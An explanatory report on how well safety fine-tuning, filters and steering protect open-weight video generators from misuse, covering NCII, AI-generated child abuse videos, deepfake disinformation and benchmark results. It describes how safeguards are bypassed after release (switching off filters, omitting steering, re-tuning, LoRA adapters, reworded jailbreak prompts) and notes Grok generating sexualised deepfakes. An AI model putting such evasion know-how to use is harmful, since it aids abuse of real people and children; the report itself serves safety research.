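# How well fine-tuning makes open video generators safe against misuse

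## What is an open video generator, and where can safeguards be placed?

A video generator is a neural network that turns a written request (a prompt), a still image or both into a short clip, now usually with sound. Most companies that build one keep it on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the trained parameters, known as weights, so that anyone can download, run, change and redistribute the model. These are called open-weight models, and some rival the best commercial services. Pinggy's vendor survey *Best Video Generation AI Models in 2026* (2026) reports that H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, ranked fourth among all text-to-video models with sound in October 2026.

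The same models can produce violent or deceptive footage, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII, sexual images or videos of a real person made or shared without consent) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Developers and academic researchers have tried to prevent this with safety fine-tuning, training a finished model a little further so that it stops producing harmful content. They have also put filters around the models and intervened during generation. How long any of these measures lasts depends on how the generator works and who holds the weights.

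### From prompt to frames

Most current generators are latent diffusion models. An encoder network compresses a video's frames into a much smaller block of numbers, called the "latent", and a matching decoder expands it back into frames. Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 compresses video 16-fold in height and width and 4-fold in time, so one position in its latent covers about 16 × 16 pixels over four frames, or 1,024 pixels.

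To make a clip, the program passes the prompt through a text encoder, which converts the words into numbers. It then fills a latent with random noise. A transformer, the type of network also used in chatbots, takes the noisy latent and the encoded prompt and estimates how to make the latent slightly cleaner. The program applies that correction and repeats the step, often a few dozen times. The decoder then turns the result into frames. *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap* lists the parts of the original HunyuanVideo as a video encoder-decoder, two text encoders, a small encoder for the step number and a transformer.

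Training runs the other way. The developer takes the latent of a real video, x₀, mixes in random noise ε, and adjusts the weights until the transformer's estimate of the noise, ε̂, comes close to the noise actually added. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, give the quantity to minimise, which in slightly simplified notation is:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖², with xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

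Here c is the prompt or other input, t is the step, and E is the average over videos, steps and noise samples. As t rises, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the latent gets noisier.

Many newer models use flow matching instead, among them Alibaba's Wan 2.2, as *Mixture of Video Experts* reports. In its simplest form the noisy latent lies on a straight line between video and noise, and the transformer estimates the direction of that line:

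L = E ‖(ε − x₀) − v̂(xₜ, t, c)‖², with xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Generation then starts from noise and follows the estimated direction back towards a video. Neither formula has a term for whether a video is harmful. Training teaches the model to reproduce whatever the data contained, so any notion of safety has to come from outside these formulas.

Two further details of the process matter for safeguards. First, early steps settle the layout and broad motion, while late steps refine appearance. Wan 2.2 has a separate sub-network for each phase. Second, many generators run the transformer twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, then amplify the difference between the two outputs so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. A negative prompt, which is text naming what the model should avoid, replaces the empty one.

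### Which weights are public

In 2025 the leading open families were Wan, HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX (from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI) and LTX-Video (from the Israeli company Lightricks). *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) included all four among the ten families it identified as popular that October, each of which had a model that had passed 10,000 downloads in a month.

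H3 has since overtaken them. MiniMax published its weights on 3 August 2026, and by early December H3 had 205 million downloads and 1,893 derivative repositories, according to company figures in 鞭牛士Bianews' *MiniMax闫俊杰：H3累计下载量破2亿次，近30天约26次/秒* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. The counts for other models also cover single repositories at different dates, so the ratios between models mean little. Hugging Face is the main site for sharing models. Its *Models* listing showed 2.23 million downloads for LTX-2.5 in late October, and an undated count on Tencent's *HunyuanVideo* page there put HunyuanVideo 1.5 at 539,000. The most-downloaded Wan model, a version of Wan 2.2, had about 179,000 downloads in the 30 days before Atlas Cloud (2026), a seller of model access, checked in August.

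Wan's place has slipped partly because Alibaba stopped publishing weights. Wan 2.2, from July 2025, is the newest general-purpose version that anyone can download. Alibaba promised weights for Wan 2.5 but never released them, according to Atlas Cloud. It also kept 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 closed, and Wan 3.0 led the text-to-video ranking in October 2026. Black Forest Labs plans to release weights for part of FLUX 3 but had not done so by October 2026. Sand.ai launched its 480-billion-parameter MAGI-2 in late November and promised to release the weights soon, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位 (*顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一*, 2026). An earlier, smaller preview version is already public.

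If a developer keeps a model's successor closed, copies of the earlier open model remain in circulation. In November 2026 a new text-to-video model from Apple appeared high on Hugging Face's trending list. EconoTimes' *Tencent model tops Hugging Face trending list with score of 316* (2026) notes that Apple built it on Wan 2.1, which was by then the equivalent of two open versions behind H3 and LTX-2.5. These models can also run without a data centre. HunyuanVideo 1.5 renders a clip in about 75 seconds on a single high-end gaming card, according to Pinggy, and compact versions of LTX-2.5 fit on a card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

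### What changes when the weights leave the server

A company that hosts its model decides what happens to every request. When OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it filtered the training data, the prompts and the finished images, required registration, and suspended suspicious accounts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Four months later, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier meant to block sexual images. Users could disable the classifier, nobody could enforce the terms, and the model's derivatives became effective tools for making non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Stability AI had also trained on weakly filtered web data, so the difference between the two cases can't be attributed to hosting alone. Hosting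 also doesn't prevent misuse if the host chooses poor safeguards. In late December 2025, users of xAI's hosted Grok widely used its image editing to make NCII.

MiniMax makes the same distinction for its own product. Its *Any License Question Ask here!*, a set of answers about H3's licence, lists protection against misuse involving minors, copyright measures, content controls and compliance with local law as things the company can enforce on its servers. MiniMax concedes that the same compliance is much harder to ensure once people have the weights, because they can then deploy, modify and redistribute the model themselves.

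Developers can also withhold part of a model. MiniMax's H3 has three modules, according to *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026), published at the release by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. By October, MiniMax had still not opened the module that raises clips to 2K resolution. By early November, a team at Nvidia had built its own tool for that job on top of H3, according to *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* (江, 2026). That project was legitimate and involved a licence from MiniMax, but it suggests that withholding a component may delay others only briefly.

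### The four places for a safeguard

A developer can place safeguards in the training data, the weights, the generation process, or the systems around the model. Outsiders cannot remove any of these safeguards from a hosted service. Once the model is openly released, the effort needed to remove a safeguard depends greatly on where it was placed.

| Place | Typical safeguard | Who can undo it after release | Effort |
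|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving harmful material out | Someone able to collect such material and train on it | Highest: the ability is weak or missing and needs building |
| Weights | Safety fine-tuning, concept removal | Someone able to train the model further, or anyone given the result | Moderate for the first person, small for everyone after |
| Generation process | Steering, fixed negative prompts | Anyone who runs the model on their own machine | Small: no training |
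| Surrounding filters | Checks on prompts or finished videos | Anyone who runs the model on their own machine | Smallest: the filter is a separate program |

Filters are the weakest safeguard because the generator works without them. A prompt filter blocks or rewrites a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter screens the finished clip, but neither changes what the model can make.

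Steering alters the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the transformer, while it generates a clip. Kundu and colleagues first generate a set of videos, use a classifier to label them safe or unsafe, and compute the single direction in the activations that best separates the two groups. During the early denoising steps, they add that direction to the activations at about half the transformer's depth. They describe the method as robust to attack, by which they mean attack by reworded prompts. Steering doesn't change the weights, so a person running the model at home can leave it out.

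Concept removal, also called erasure or unlearning, changes a model's weights so that it no longer generates a chosen thing, such as nudity or one person's face. Users can't simply switch it off, but Kamachee and colleagues judge most current methods brittle because adversarial prompts or a short round of further training can partly undo them. Some researchers therefore work on immunisation, which is training meant to make harmful re-tuning slow or ineffective. It also matters whether safeguards are added before release, because a developer who publishes a safer version of a public model cannot recall the old one. A hosting company can replace a model for all its users at once.

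Filtering the training data is the safeguard that requires the most work from an attacker. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never saw explicit material can still learn to generate it through enough fine-tuning, but someone has to do that fine-tuning before anyone can misuse the model this way. Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer filtered the data well. Alibaba reported scoring and filtering all the training data for Wan 2.1 but gave no details. The European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* entry has no explicit description of the data sources for Wan 2.2, and its *HunyuanVideo* entry has none for version 1.5.

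### Five kinds of user

Whether a safeguard works depends on who is using the generator. Someone who types ordinary prompts and doesn't modify the generator faces every safeguard the developer shipped. Someone who writes jailbreak prompts, rewording a request until one version gets through, faces the same safeguards but chooses wording to evade them. Neither needs access to the model's weights, and both can use a hosted service or a website that someone else runs.

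Re-tuning, meaning further training by someone else after release, requires the weights. Most of it may well be harmless. The American company Pika trained H3 further so that it needs fewer steps per clip and gives film-makers more control, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* ranks the result second among open models, behind H3. Such training may still weaken the safeguards by accident, because it changes the same weights that safety fine-tuning had set. Someone who re-tunes for harmful purposes is trying to weaken the safeguards, and needs example material, computing time and some skill.

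An adapter cuts the computing and storage that both need. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction beside them. A transformer consists largely of big matrices. One with 4096 rows and 4096 columns holds 16.8 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every one of them. LoRA writes the change as the product of two thin matrices:

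W′ = W + B·A, where B is 4096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4096

The two thin matrices hold 65,536 weights each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. The 16 is the adapter's rank, which limits how complicated the change can be. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but makes the adapter larger. If the same proportion held throughout HunyuanVideo 1.5, which has 8.3 billion parameters, an adapter would have about 65 million weights. At two bytes per weight, it would take up about 130 megabytes, compared with nearly 17 gigabytes for the model.

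Because the correction is a separate file, people can share it, load it, unload it and combine it with others. Many adapters are harmless, including several that Lightricks itself made for its *LTX-2.5* collection. But if a developer ships a safeguard as an adapter, users can avoid it by not loading it.

It also creates the last kind of user, who downloads an adapter that another person made. This user needs only the model and the adapter file, with no training data or knowledge of training. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a few developers release models, sharing sites host them, modifiers produce and upload specialised variants, and applications built on those variants reach people with no technical skill. Thousands of people can use a model that one person has re-tuned, so an estimate of the effort needed to break a safeguard applies only to the person who does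 the re-tuning.

### How researchers score safety

The simplest score is the nudity rate, the share of generated frames in which an automatic detector finds nudity. Researchers measure it on the same prompts before and after adding a safeguard. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, usually jailbreak prompts, that still produce the forbidden content. Kundu and colleagues instead report a safety rate, the share of videos that a classifier scores above a chosen safety threshold.

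Safety rates can be compared only within the same benchmark. Before steering, the small version of Wan 2.1 had a safety rate of 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.24 on another. Steering raised both rates by 0.20, to 0.72 and 0.44, so the model scored higher on the first benchmark without steering than on the second with it.

A safeguard can also score well on safety by ruining the model's output. When Kundu and colleagues applied their steering too late in the transformer, the safety rate rose to a perfect 1.0 because the videos had collapsed. Studies therefore also need to measure what the model can still do. Kundu and colleagues had an automatic judge compare steered and unsteered clips, where a 50% win rate means equal quality. For one image-to-video version of Wan 2.2, the safety rate rose from 0.44 to 0.65, but the steered clips won on visual quality only 13% of the time. That comparison used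 prompts from safety benchmarks. To learn whether the model can still produce harmless content, researchers also need to test harmless prompts, especially ones close to the removed concept, such as swimmers, classical statues or a medical lesson.

The detectors also make mistakes. They can mistake bare shoulders or skin-coloured fabric for nudity, and miss bodies that are blurred, partly hidden or drawn in an unusual style. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless frames, a model that produces no nudity would still score 2%, and a score of 3% would be hard to tell from success. Counting frames can also understate how many clips are explicit. If ten clips in a hundred show nudity for half their length, the nudity rate is 5%, though 10% of the clips are explicit. A classifier that helped to build a safeguard may overstate how well it works, so Kundu and colleagues repeated their scoring with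 a second classifier that had played no part in finding the direction. Nudity detectors also cannot establish consent, which the definition of NCII depends on.

These scores usually come from prompting the model as released, so they cover the first two kinds of user but not those who re-tune the model or load an adapter. Some developers of the ten popular families in 2025 reported testing for sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues found none that mentioned testing a model after harmful fine-tuning.

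## What misuse has followed the release of open video models?

Sexual content is the best-documented misuse of open video models. People have also used AI video for hoaxes and political deception, but in most cases nobody seems to have identified the generator.

### The first day of Wan 2.1

Alibaba released the weights of Wan 2.1 in February 2025. Hobbyists who make AI pornography began using it within about 24 hours and shared dozens of short clips, according to *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media. The site also looked at a Telegram channel where people share non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and where HunyuanVideo was already popular. One member welcomed Wan as an improvement on HunyuanVideo and wrote that somebody had already made a first LoRA adapter for Wan, for a particular sex act.

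Pornographic clips in one community and enthusiasm for Wan in another are weaker evidence than confirmed non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) made with the model would be. HunyuanVideo has a more direct link to NCII, since members of a channel devoted to such imagery already favoured it. The speed of uptake also leaves a developer almost no time to add a safeguard after release.

### Which models people use for sexual videos

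In November 2025 Kamachee and colleagues tried to measure this more broadly. They examined over 50 websites, apps and chat servers and kept the few where they could count search results: six Reddit forums, the model-sharing site CivitAI and a site that archives CivitAI material. Three of the forums deal with AI art in general and three with sexual material, and each has more than 100,000 members.

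For each of the ten popular open families, the researchers counted results in sexual and other content, then converted the counts into shares. A family with 20% of the sexual content and 10% of the other content has a ratio of 2, meaning it appears in sexual content twice as often as its general popularity would predict. The table shows the four families that Kamachee and colleagues single out. Each cell gives the share of sexual content, the share of other content and, in brackets, the ratio.

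| Family | Reddit hits | Model hits, CivitAI and archive | Videos on CivitAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% / 15.8% (2.54) | 62.0% / 41.2% (1.50) | 94.1% / 90.6% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% / 24.0% (1.90) | 7.8% / 8.8% (0.89) | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% / 8.7% (0.70) | 15.9% / 23.7% (0.67) | 4.9% / 3.3% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 10.9% (0.04) | 5.9% / 2.5% (2.33) | 1.0% / 6.1% (0.17) |

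Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use all four families disproportionately for sexual content. They have good evidence for Wan, the only family with a ratio above 1 on every measure. Its ratio for CivitAI videos is only slightly above 1, but Wan accounted for 91% of the nonsexual videos, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.10 even if people had made every sexual video with Wan. The other three families together accounted for 9% of the nonsexual videos and 6% of the sexual ones.

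The conclusion is doubtful for HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. Each has a ratio above 1 on one of the three measures, but not the same one. Their average ratios are 0.95 and 0.85, so both turn up slightly less in sexual content than their popularity would predict. Stable Video Diffusion, an older model from Stability AI, had a larger share of the sexual hits on Reddit than Wan did, but it was slightly under-represented among sexual models on CivitAI and the archive.

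Search hits are also a crude measure. A post complaining that a model can't produce nudity counts as much as a post showing that it can. Three of the model family names, Wan, Cosmos and Mochi, are also ordinary words, so some hits may be unrelated to the models. The researchers found sexual videos on CivitAI by searching for explicit terms, which would miss videos labelled differently. They also left out clips made by animating the output of an image generator, although they describe these as a substantial fraction of AI videos online.

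A bigger problem is that sexual content is a stand-in for NCII. For ethical and legal reasons, Kamachee and colleagues did not search for NCII, and assumed that a model's popularity for sexual content indicates its popularity for NCII. That's plausible, since both call for realistic bodies and movement, and the researchers saw no sign that people used any of these model families mainly for cartoons. But someone making NCII also needs a convincing likeness of a particular person, and might choose a different model to get it. People who make NCII often share it in private channels that a search can't reach. Six months before the count, CivitAI had also banned models designed to imitate real people, so it may have held fewer tools for NCII than its sexual content would suggest.

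It is also unclear from the counts why people chose Wan. Kamachee and colleagues suspect weak safeguards, and they may be right, but Wan also dominated the ordinary videos on CivitAI, so quality and ease of use probably explain much of its lead. Mochi 1, from the company Genmo, had 0.7% of the sexual model hits and 13.6% of the other model hits, although Genmo mentioned no safety fine-tuning or concept removal. Nvidia was the only one of the ten developers to describe such measures at any length. Its Cosmos family had almost no sexual hits on Reddit, but its 3.0% share of the sexual model hits was only slightly below its 3.7% share of the others. Nvidia also built Cosmos for robotics and similar uses, so people had less reason to try it for pornography.

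The counts do support the narrower claim that Wan was by far the leading open model family for sexual video on CivitAI in late 2025. They predate H3's release by nine months.

### Adapters that imitate real people

Figures on likenesses of real people are better for image models than for video models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model variant on CivitAI that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 variants, uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024 and downloaded 14.9 million times. The 2,804 accounts that uploaded them averaged about 12 each, but one account uploaded 975 and almost half uploaded only one. Creators had tagged 80% of the variants as LoRA adapters. Despite the "Celebrity" tag, some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

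The researchers then hand-labelled a smaller set of 15,349 variants of the image models Stable Diffusion and Flux, taken from CivitAI and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those targeted women.

Not all of these adapters are tools for NCII. About 15% of the celebrity variants had a tag that hinted at sexual content, and well under 1% had an explicit one. However, CivitAI prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to leave such tags off. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, and download counts don't show what people made with the adapters. They also studied only public adapters, so the total leaves out any shared privately.

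These findings are relevant to video for two reasons. First, adapters spread quickly once a better base model appears. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and by December 44% of new Flux adapters on CivitAI imitated real people. Developers of open video models could therefore expect the same demand. Second, an image-to-video model starts from a picture, so it need not have been trained on the person shown. Even if a developer removed every celebrity's name and face from such a model, a user could still supply a photograph or an AI-generated still.

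### Child sexual abuse videos

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that searches for CSAM online and works to remove it. Its analysts found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The IWF reported this as a 26,362% rise in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). By March, it had revised the 2025 figure to 3,443 and the rise to 26,385% in *Harm without limits* (2026).

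The percentage is so large mainly because there were only 13 videos in 2024. Analysts assessed 63,682 criminal videos in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, and about 5% of them were AI videos. But analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the others.

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that the combined number of AI stills and videos rose by only 14% in 2025, to 8,029. Videos rose by more than 3,400, so stills must have fallen, from roughly 7,000 to roughly 4,500. Part of the increase in videos may therefore come from people who were already producing abuse images and switched to video. The IWF's analysts say they have seen such a shift, although the charity doesn't record it.

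The timing of the rise in AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse is consistent with a role for open models. IWF (2025) counted two such videos in the first half of 2024, 11 in the second half (inferred from the yearly total), and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. The jump came just after the release of HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1, but closed generators were also improving over the same period. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the spread of open-source video models "may also have contributed", alongside changes in where analysts searched and what the public reported.

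Offenders' advice to one another is stronger evidence. In *Harm without limits*, the IWF calls open-source systems offenders' "tool of choice" because they run offline and nobody moderates the prompts. On some dark-web forums, offenders advise against hosted tools such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban members who try to use them, because offenders worry that a company could keep records and trace them. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one forum, some built to imitate known victims. The IWF does not say what proportion of the videos came from each generator, so its figures can't be used to compare Wan with HunyuanVideo, or open models with closed ones.

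The true number of videos is probably higher than the count. Analysts label a video as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they may record a convincing one as real footage. They can also see little of what people keep offline or exchange through encrypted networks.

There is no equivalent video count for 2026 yet. In October, IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), citing the Guardian, notes that these are stills only. Stills have therefore risen again after falling in 2025, which suggests that any switch to video was partial.

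Children are also reporting more sexual images of themselves that they believe are fake. Young people in Britain made 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that these reports include images altered without AI.

### Hoaxes and political deception

Open models are much harder to connect to disinformation. Of five cases from August to November 2026, none has a known link to an open generator. One points to a closed generator, and the generators in the other four appear to be unidentified.

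A clip of a ship disappearing under a huge wave circulated as real in October. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) ran it through two detection tools, which both rated it likely to be AI-generated. One identified Seedance 2, a closed model from ByteDance, as the probable source. Copies labelled as AI had been online since at least March. A similar hoax in November showed waves flooding Gordon's Bay in South Africa, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it to a TikTok video with an AI label. In both cases, the AI label on an earlier copy did not prevent the video from later circulating as real.

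The political cases are more serious. In August, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers appearing to call for surrender. The clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to research by the monitoring company NewsGuard, summarised in gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). In September, AI videos of far-right protests in Europe spread online, as reported in Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026).

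The largest of the five was a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts aimed at Canadians. Steel (2026) found in *Stolen Faces* that it had posted 3,201 videos about the trade war between the United States and Canada since 7 August, with 22.1 million views. The network took the faces of real influencers, gave them AI voices and redrew their lips to match a new script. The operators may not have needed a general video generator, because they were altering existing footage rather than generating whole scenes.

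Five cases are too few to estimate how often open models are involved, and investigators are likely to miss their involvement. People who run a model themselves can strip out metadata that might identify it. A detection tool can name a generator only if its makers have trained it to recognise that generator, and even then the result is a probability. Figures on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections don't provide an estimate either, because they don't show which tools the campaigns used.

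The subjects of these videos also limit what the usual safeguards could achieve. A useful video generator should be able to show waves, a protest march and a politician speaking. Removing nudity from a model would not have affected any of the five cases. A developer might prevent the model from depicting certain politicians by name, but an operator could avoid that restriction by starting with real footage.

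### Grok and the misuse of a closed service

Closed services can also be misused on a very large scale. Users made sexualised images with Grok's image editor in late December 2025 and kept making them into the new year. On 8 January 2026 the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 in a single hour, which Kamachee and colleagues cite as the peak. These were still images, not videos, and "sexualised" covers more than nudity, but people could make them without a download, an adapter or a powerful computer.

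xAI had also chosen to permit sexual material in its video generator, Grok Imagine. In the Reddit search of November 2025, before the scandal, Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7% of the sexual hits. Kamachee and colleagues give it a ratio of 0.58, well below the 1.39 they report there for Wan and the 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion. Those two ratios are on a different scale from the ones in their main results, where both families score 1.83 times as high. If the same factor applies to Grok, its ratio becomes about 1.06. That is still lower than Wan and Stable Video Diffusion, but higher than the other eight open families.

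The Grok scandal and the IWF's findings seem to involve different groups of people. Many Grok users made sexualised images through a mainstream service that could link the requests to their accounts. The offenders on the dark-web forums avoid hosted services for that reason. Better safeguards on hosted services could therefore prevent much casual abuse while barely affecting people who already run models offline.

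xAI used only part of the control that hosting gives a company. After a public backlash, X restricted some of the sexual deepfakes, although NBC News reported that Grok would still make them.

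## How well do prompt filters and steering during generation work?

Prompt and output filters run outside the model, while negative prompts, steering and a method called SAFREE change how the model generates a clip.

### Filters before and after generation

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. A better one converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and blocks it if they are close to those for a forbidden phrase, which catches some synonyms. Other filters use a language model to judge the prompt, or rewrite the prompt instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a rewriting step that removed public figures' names from prompts. Output filters are usually image classifiers. Sora's classifiers checked one or two frames per second and withheld the clip if they found a violation.

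*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of the two kinds. It uses 4,400 harmful prompts, more than half of them from real users of video generators, in 12 categories: explicit sexual content, suggestive content, violence, gore, depictions of public figures, discrimination, politics, crime, disturbing scenes, misinformation, copyright and "temporal risk", which covers clips in which every frame looks harmless but the sequence does not. GPT-4 judged one frame per second of each clip. Sixty volunteers also judged clips and mostly agreed with GPT-4, though less so on disturbing content. The table gives the share of clips that GPT-4 judged unsafe in four of the categories.

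| Generator | Filters | Pornography | Gore | Political sensitivity | Temporal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | Prompt only | 22.3% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 81.3% |
| Runway Gen-2 | Output only | 0.4% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 10.1% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Both | 0.1% | 19.4% | 70.2% | 2.7% |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | None | 49.2% | 57.4% | 31.8% | 3.7% |

The two generators with output filters produced almost no pornography, probably because a classifier can recognise an explicit image however the user worded the request. Pika's prompt filter did better on political subjects, where names and keywords make requests easy to identify. But these are four different generators, so differences other than their filters could also explain the results. Pika produced more gore with a prompt filter than Open-Sora did with none, and Miao and colleagues suspect that Gen-2 avoided blood because of its training. Filters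 also catch only what they are designed to detect. When asked for public figures, all four generators depicted them in more than 84% of clips.

Miao and colleagues concluded that safety and usability trade off. Pika was the best of the four generators at continuous action, and it had by far the highest temporal risk. Open-Sora produced much less borderline pornography (19.7%) than explicit pornography, apparently because it did not understand innuendo. Miao and colleagues expected the risks to grow as generators improved. That is plausible for subtle content, but a weak model offers little protection against plain requests. Open-Sora, for example, had the highest overall unsafe rate of the four, at 53.9%.

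More recent filters are fairly accurate. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the service's checks blocked 96.0% of sexual clips that didn't use a real person's likeness, and let 96.2% of harmless clips through. OpenAI measured this with adversarial prompts on a version of the model without safety restrictions. If 100 out of 100,000 requests would lead to a sexual clip, a filter with these rates would block 96 of those clips and about 3,800 harmless ones. Ordinary requests are probably easier to judge than OpenAI's test prompts, so there should be fewer false alarms in practice, but a filter for a rare harm can still easily block more harmless clips than harmful ones.

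### Harmless pictures with harmless prompts

Many generators also accept a starting image, which a text-only filter cannot check. A prompt asking for two people to hug is harmless on its own, and so is a photograph of two rival presidential candidates, but together they can produce a convincing video of a hug that never happened.

In *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 392 prompts, each paired with a starting image, in ten categories, including violence, sexual content, privacy and misinformation. They used GPT-4 to describe risky scenes, searched image and video collections for pictures, and discarded unsuitable ones by hand. GPT-4 then wrote a prompt for each picture, and the researchers reviewed the prompts. They ran the pairs through five generators and had GPT-4o score how unsafe each clip was.

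CogVideoX had the highest average unsafety score, 44.5, followed by two other open models, Open-Sora-Plan (33.6) and I2VGen-XL (31.0). On self-harm alone, CogVideoX scored 70.8. The two commercial services scored lower, with Kling 1.0 averaging 24.7 and Runway's Gen-3 Turbo 17.1. Their filters rejected some requests. However, Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest quality score, and a clip that doesn't follow a harmful prompt is less likely to be harmful. All five generators date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current generators.

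Ma and colleagues also tested two ready-made filters, Llama Guard for the prompts and LLaVA-Guard for the images. They report an 80% failure rate across seven of the ten categories. Both filters did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the wording often reveals the intention, but Llama Guard still caught only 35% of the self-harm prompts. Not every failure comes from a hidden combination, because some prompts in the benchmark openly describe violence and gave Llama Guard all the information it needed.

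A filter that reads the prompt and image together should do better. In 2024, OpenAI's filters for Sora checked the prompt, any uploaded media and the output together. *ConceptGuard* (2025) proposes a detector trained on combinations of text and image, followed by a step that suppresses the risky concept in the generator's input. It beat earlier methods on two test sets, but its developers built both.

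Reworded requests get past filters more often than plain ones. In Ma and colleagues' test, the text filter caught 35% of the original self-harm prompts, but only 9% of one reworded set and 13% of another. It caught none of the misinformation prompts, reworded or not. Rewording also had a drawback for the user, since CogVideoX followed the new prompts less well and its unsafety score on self-harm fell from 70.8 to 32.0 and 40.5. Open-Sora-Plan's score barely changed.

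Kundu and colleagues found a smaller effect with another filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, in front of the small version of Wan 2.1. It raised the safety rate from 0.52 to 0.67 on standard prompts and from 0.42 to 0.61 on adversarial ones. They describe this as a collapse, but the filter helped slightly more on the adversarial prompts. It was also an odd choice, since Meta designed it to protect AI agents from malicious instructions, not to recognise requests for explicit video.

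### Negative prompts and SAFREE

A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the second of the transformer's two runs at each step. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, write the combined noise estimate as:

ε = (1 + ω) · ε̂(z, p) − ω · ε̂(z, n)

Here z is the noisy latent, p the prompt, n the negative prompt and ω the strength. Subtracting the second estimate pushes the clip away from whatever n describes. The method needs no training, but the user can change or delete n.

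Yoon and colleagues' SAFREE is more selective. It edits the prompt, sets how many steps use the edited version, and adjusts the model's features during generation. Later papers tend to describe it only as a way of editing prompts.

The editing starts with a list of words for the unwanted concept. The text encoder turns each into a vector, and together these vectors span a "toxic subspace", C. SAFREE then leaves out one token of the prompt at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and averages the rest. If the average moves away from C when a token is missing, that token was pulling the prompt towards the concept. In symbols, the distance without token i is:

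dᵢ = ‖(I − P_C) · p̄ᵢ‖

where p̄ᵢ is the average of the other tokens, I is the identity matrix and P_C is the projection onto C. SAFREE flags a token if its distance is more than 1% above the mean distance for the others. It then replaces the token's vector:

pᵢ → P_I · (I − P_C) · pᵢ

The factor (I − P_C) removes the part in the toxic subspace. P_I then projects the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's own vectors, so that the sentence remains a coherent input for the model. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, replacing the token with a blank also reduced harmful images, but it lowered image quality more than this projection did.

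Next, SAFREE compares the original prompt p with its projected version p′ and sets the number of steps that use the edited prompt:

t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p′))

The more the projection changes the prompt, the higher t′ is, but the formula only allows values from five to nine. During those t′ steps, SAFREE also compares the coarse, low-frequency features that the two prompts produce and weakens any that the edited prompt has made stronger. Yoon and colleagues credit the prompt editing and the step count, not the feature adjustment, with making SAFREE work on other kinds of model, including video generators. That may be why later papers leave the adjustment out.

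On CogVideoX-5B, SAFREE reduced the share of unsafe clips from 75.8% to 30.3% for sexual prompts and from 92.6% to 48.1% for animal abuse. For racist content, the share fell only from 73.3% to 64.4%, perhaps because a few keywords don't capture it. The test was small. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with 25 unsafe clips out of 33 before SAFREE and 10 after.

Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T2VUnlearning*, compared negative prompts with SAFREE on detailed descriptions of nudity. They measured these nudity rates:

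| Model | No safeguard | Negative prompt | SAFREE |
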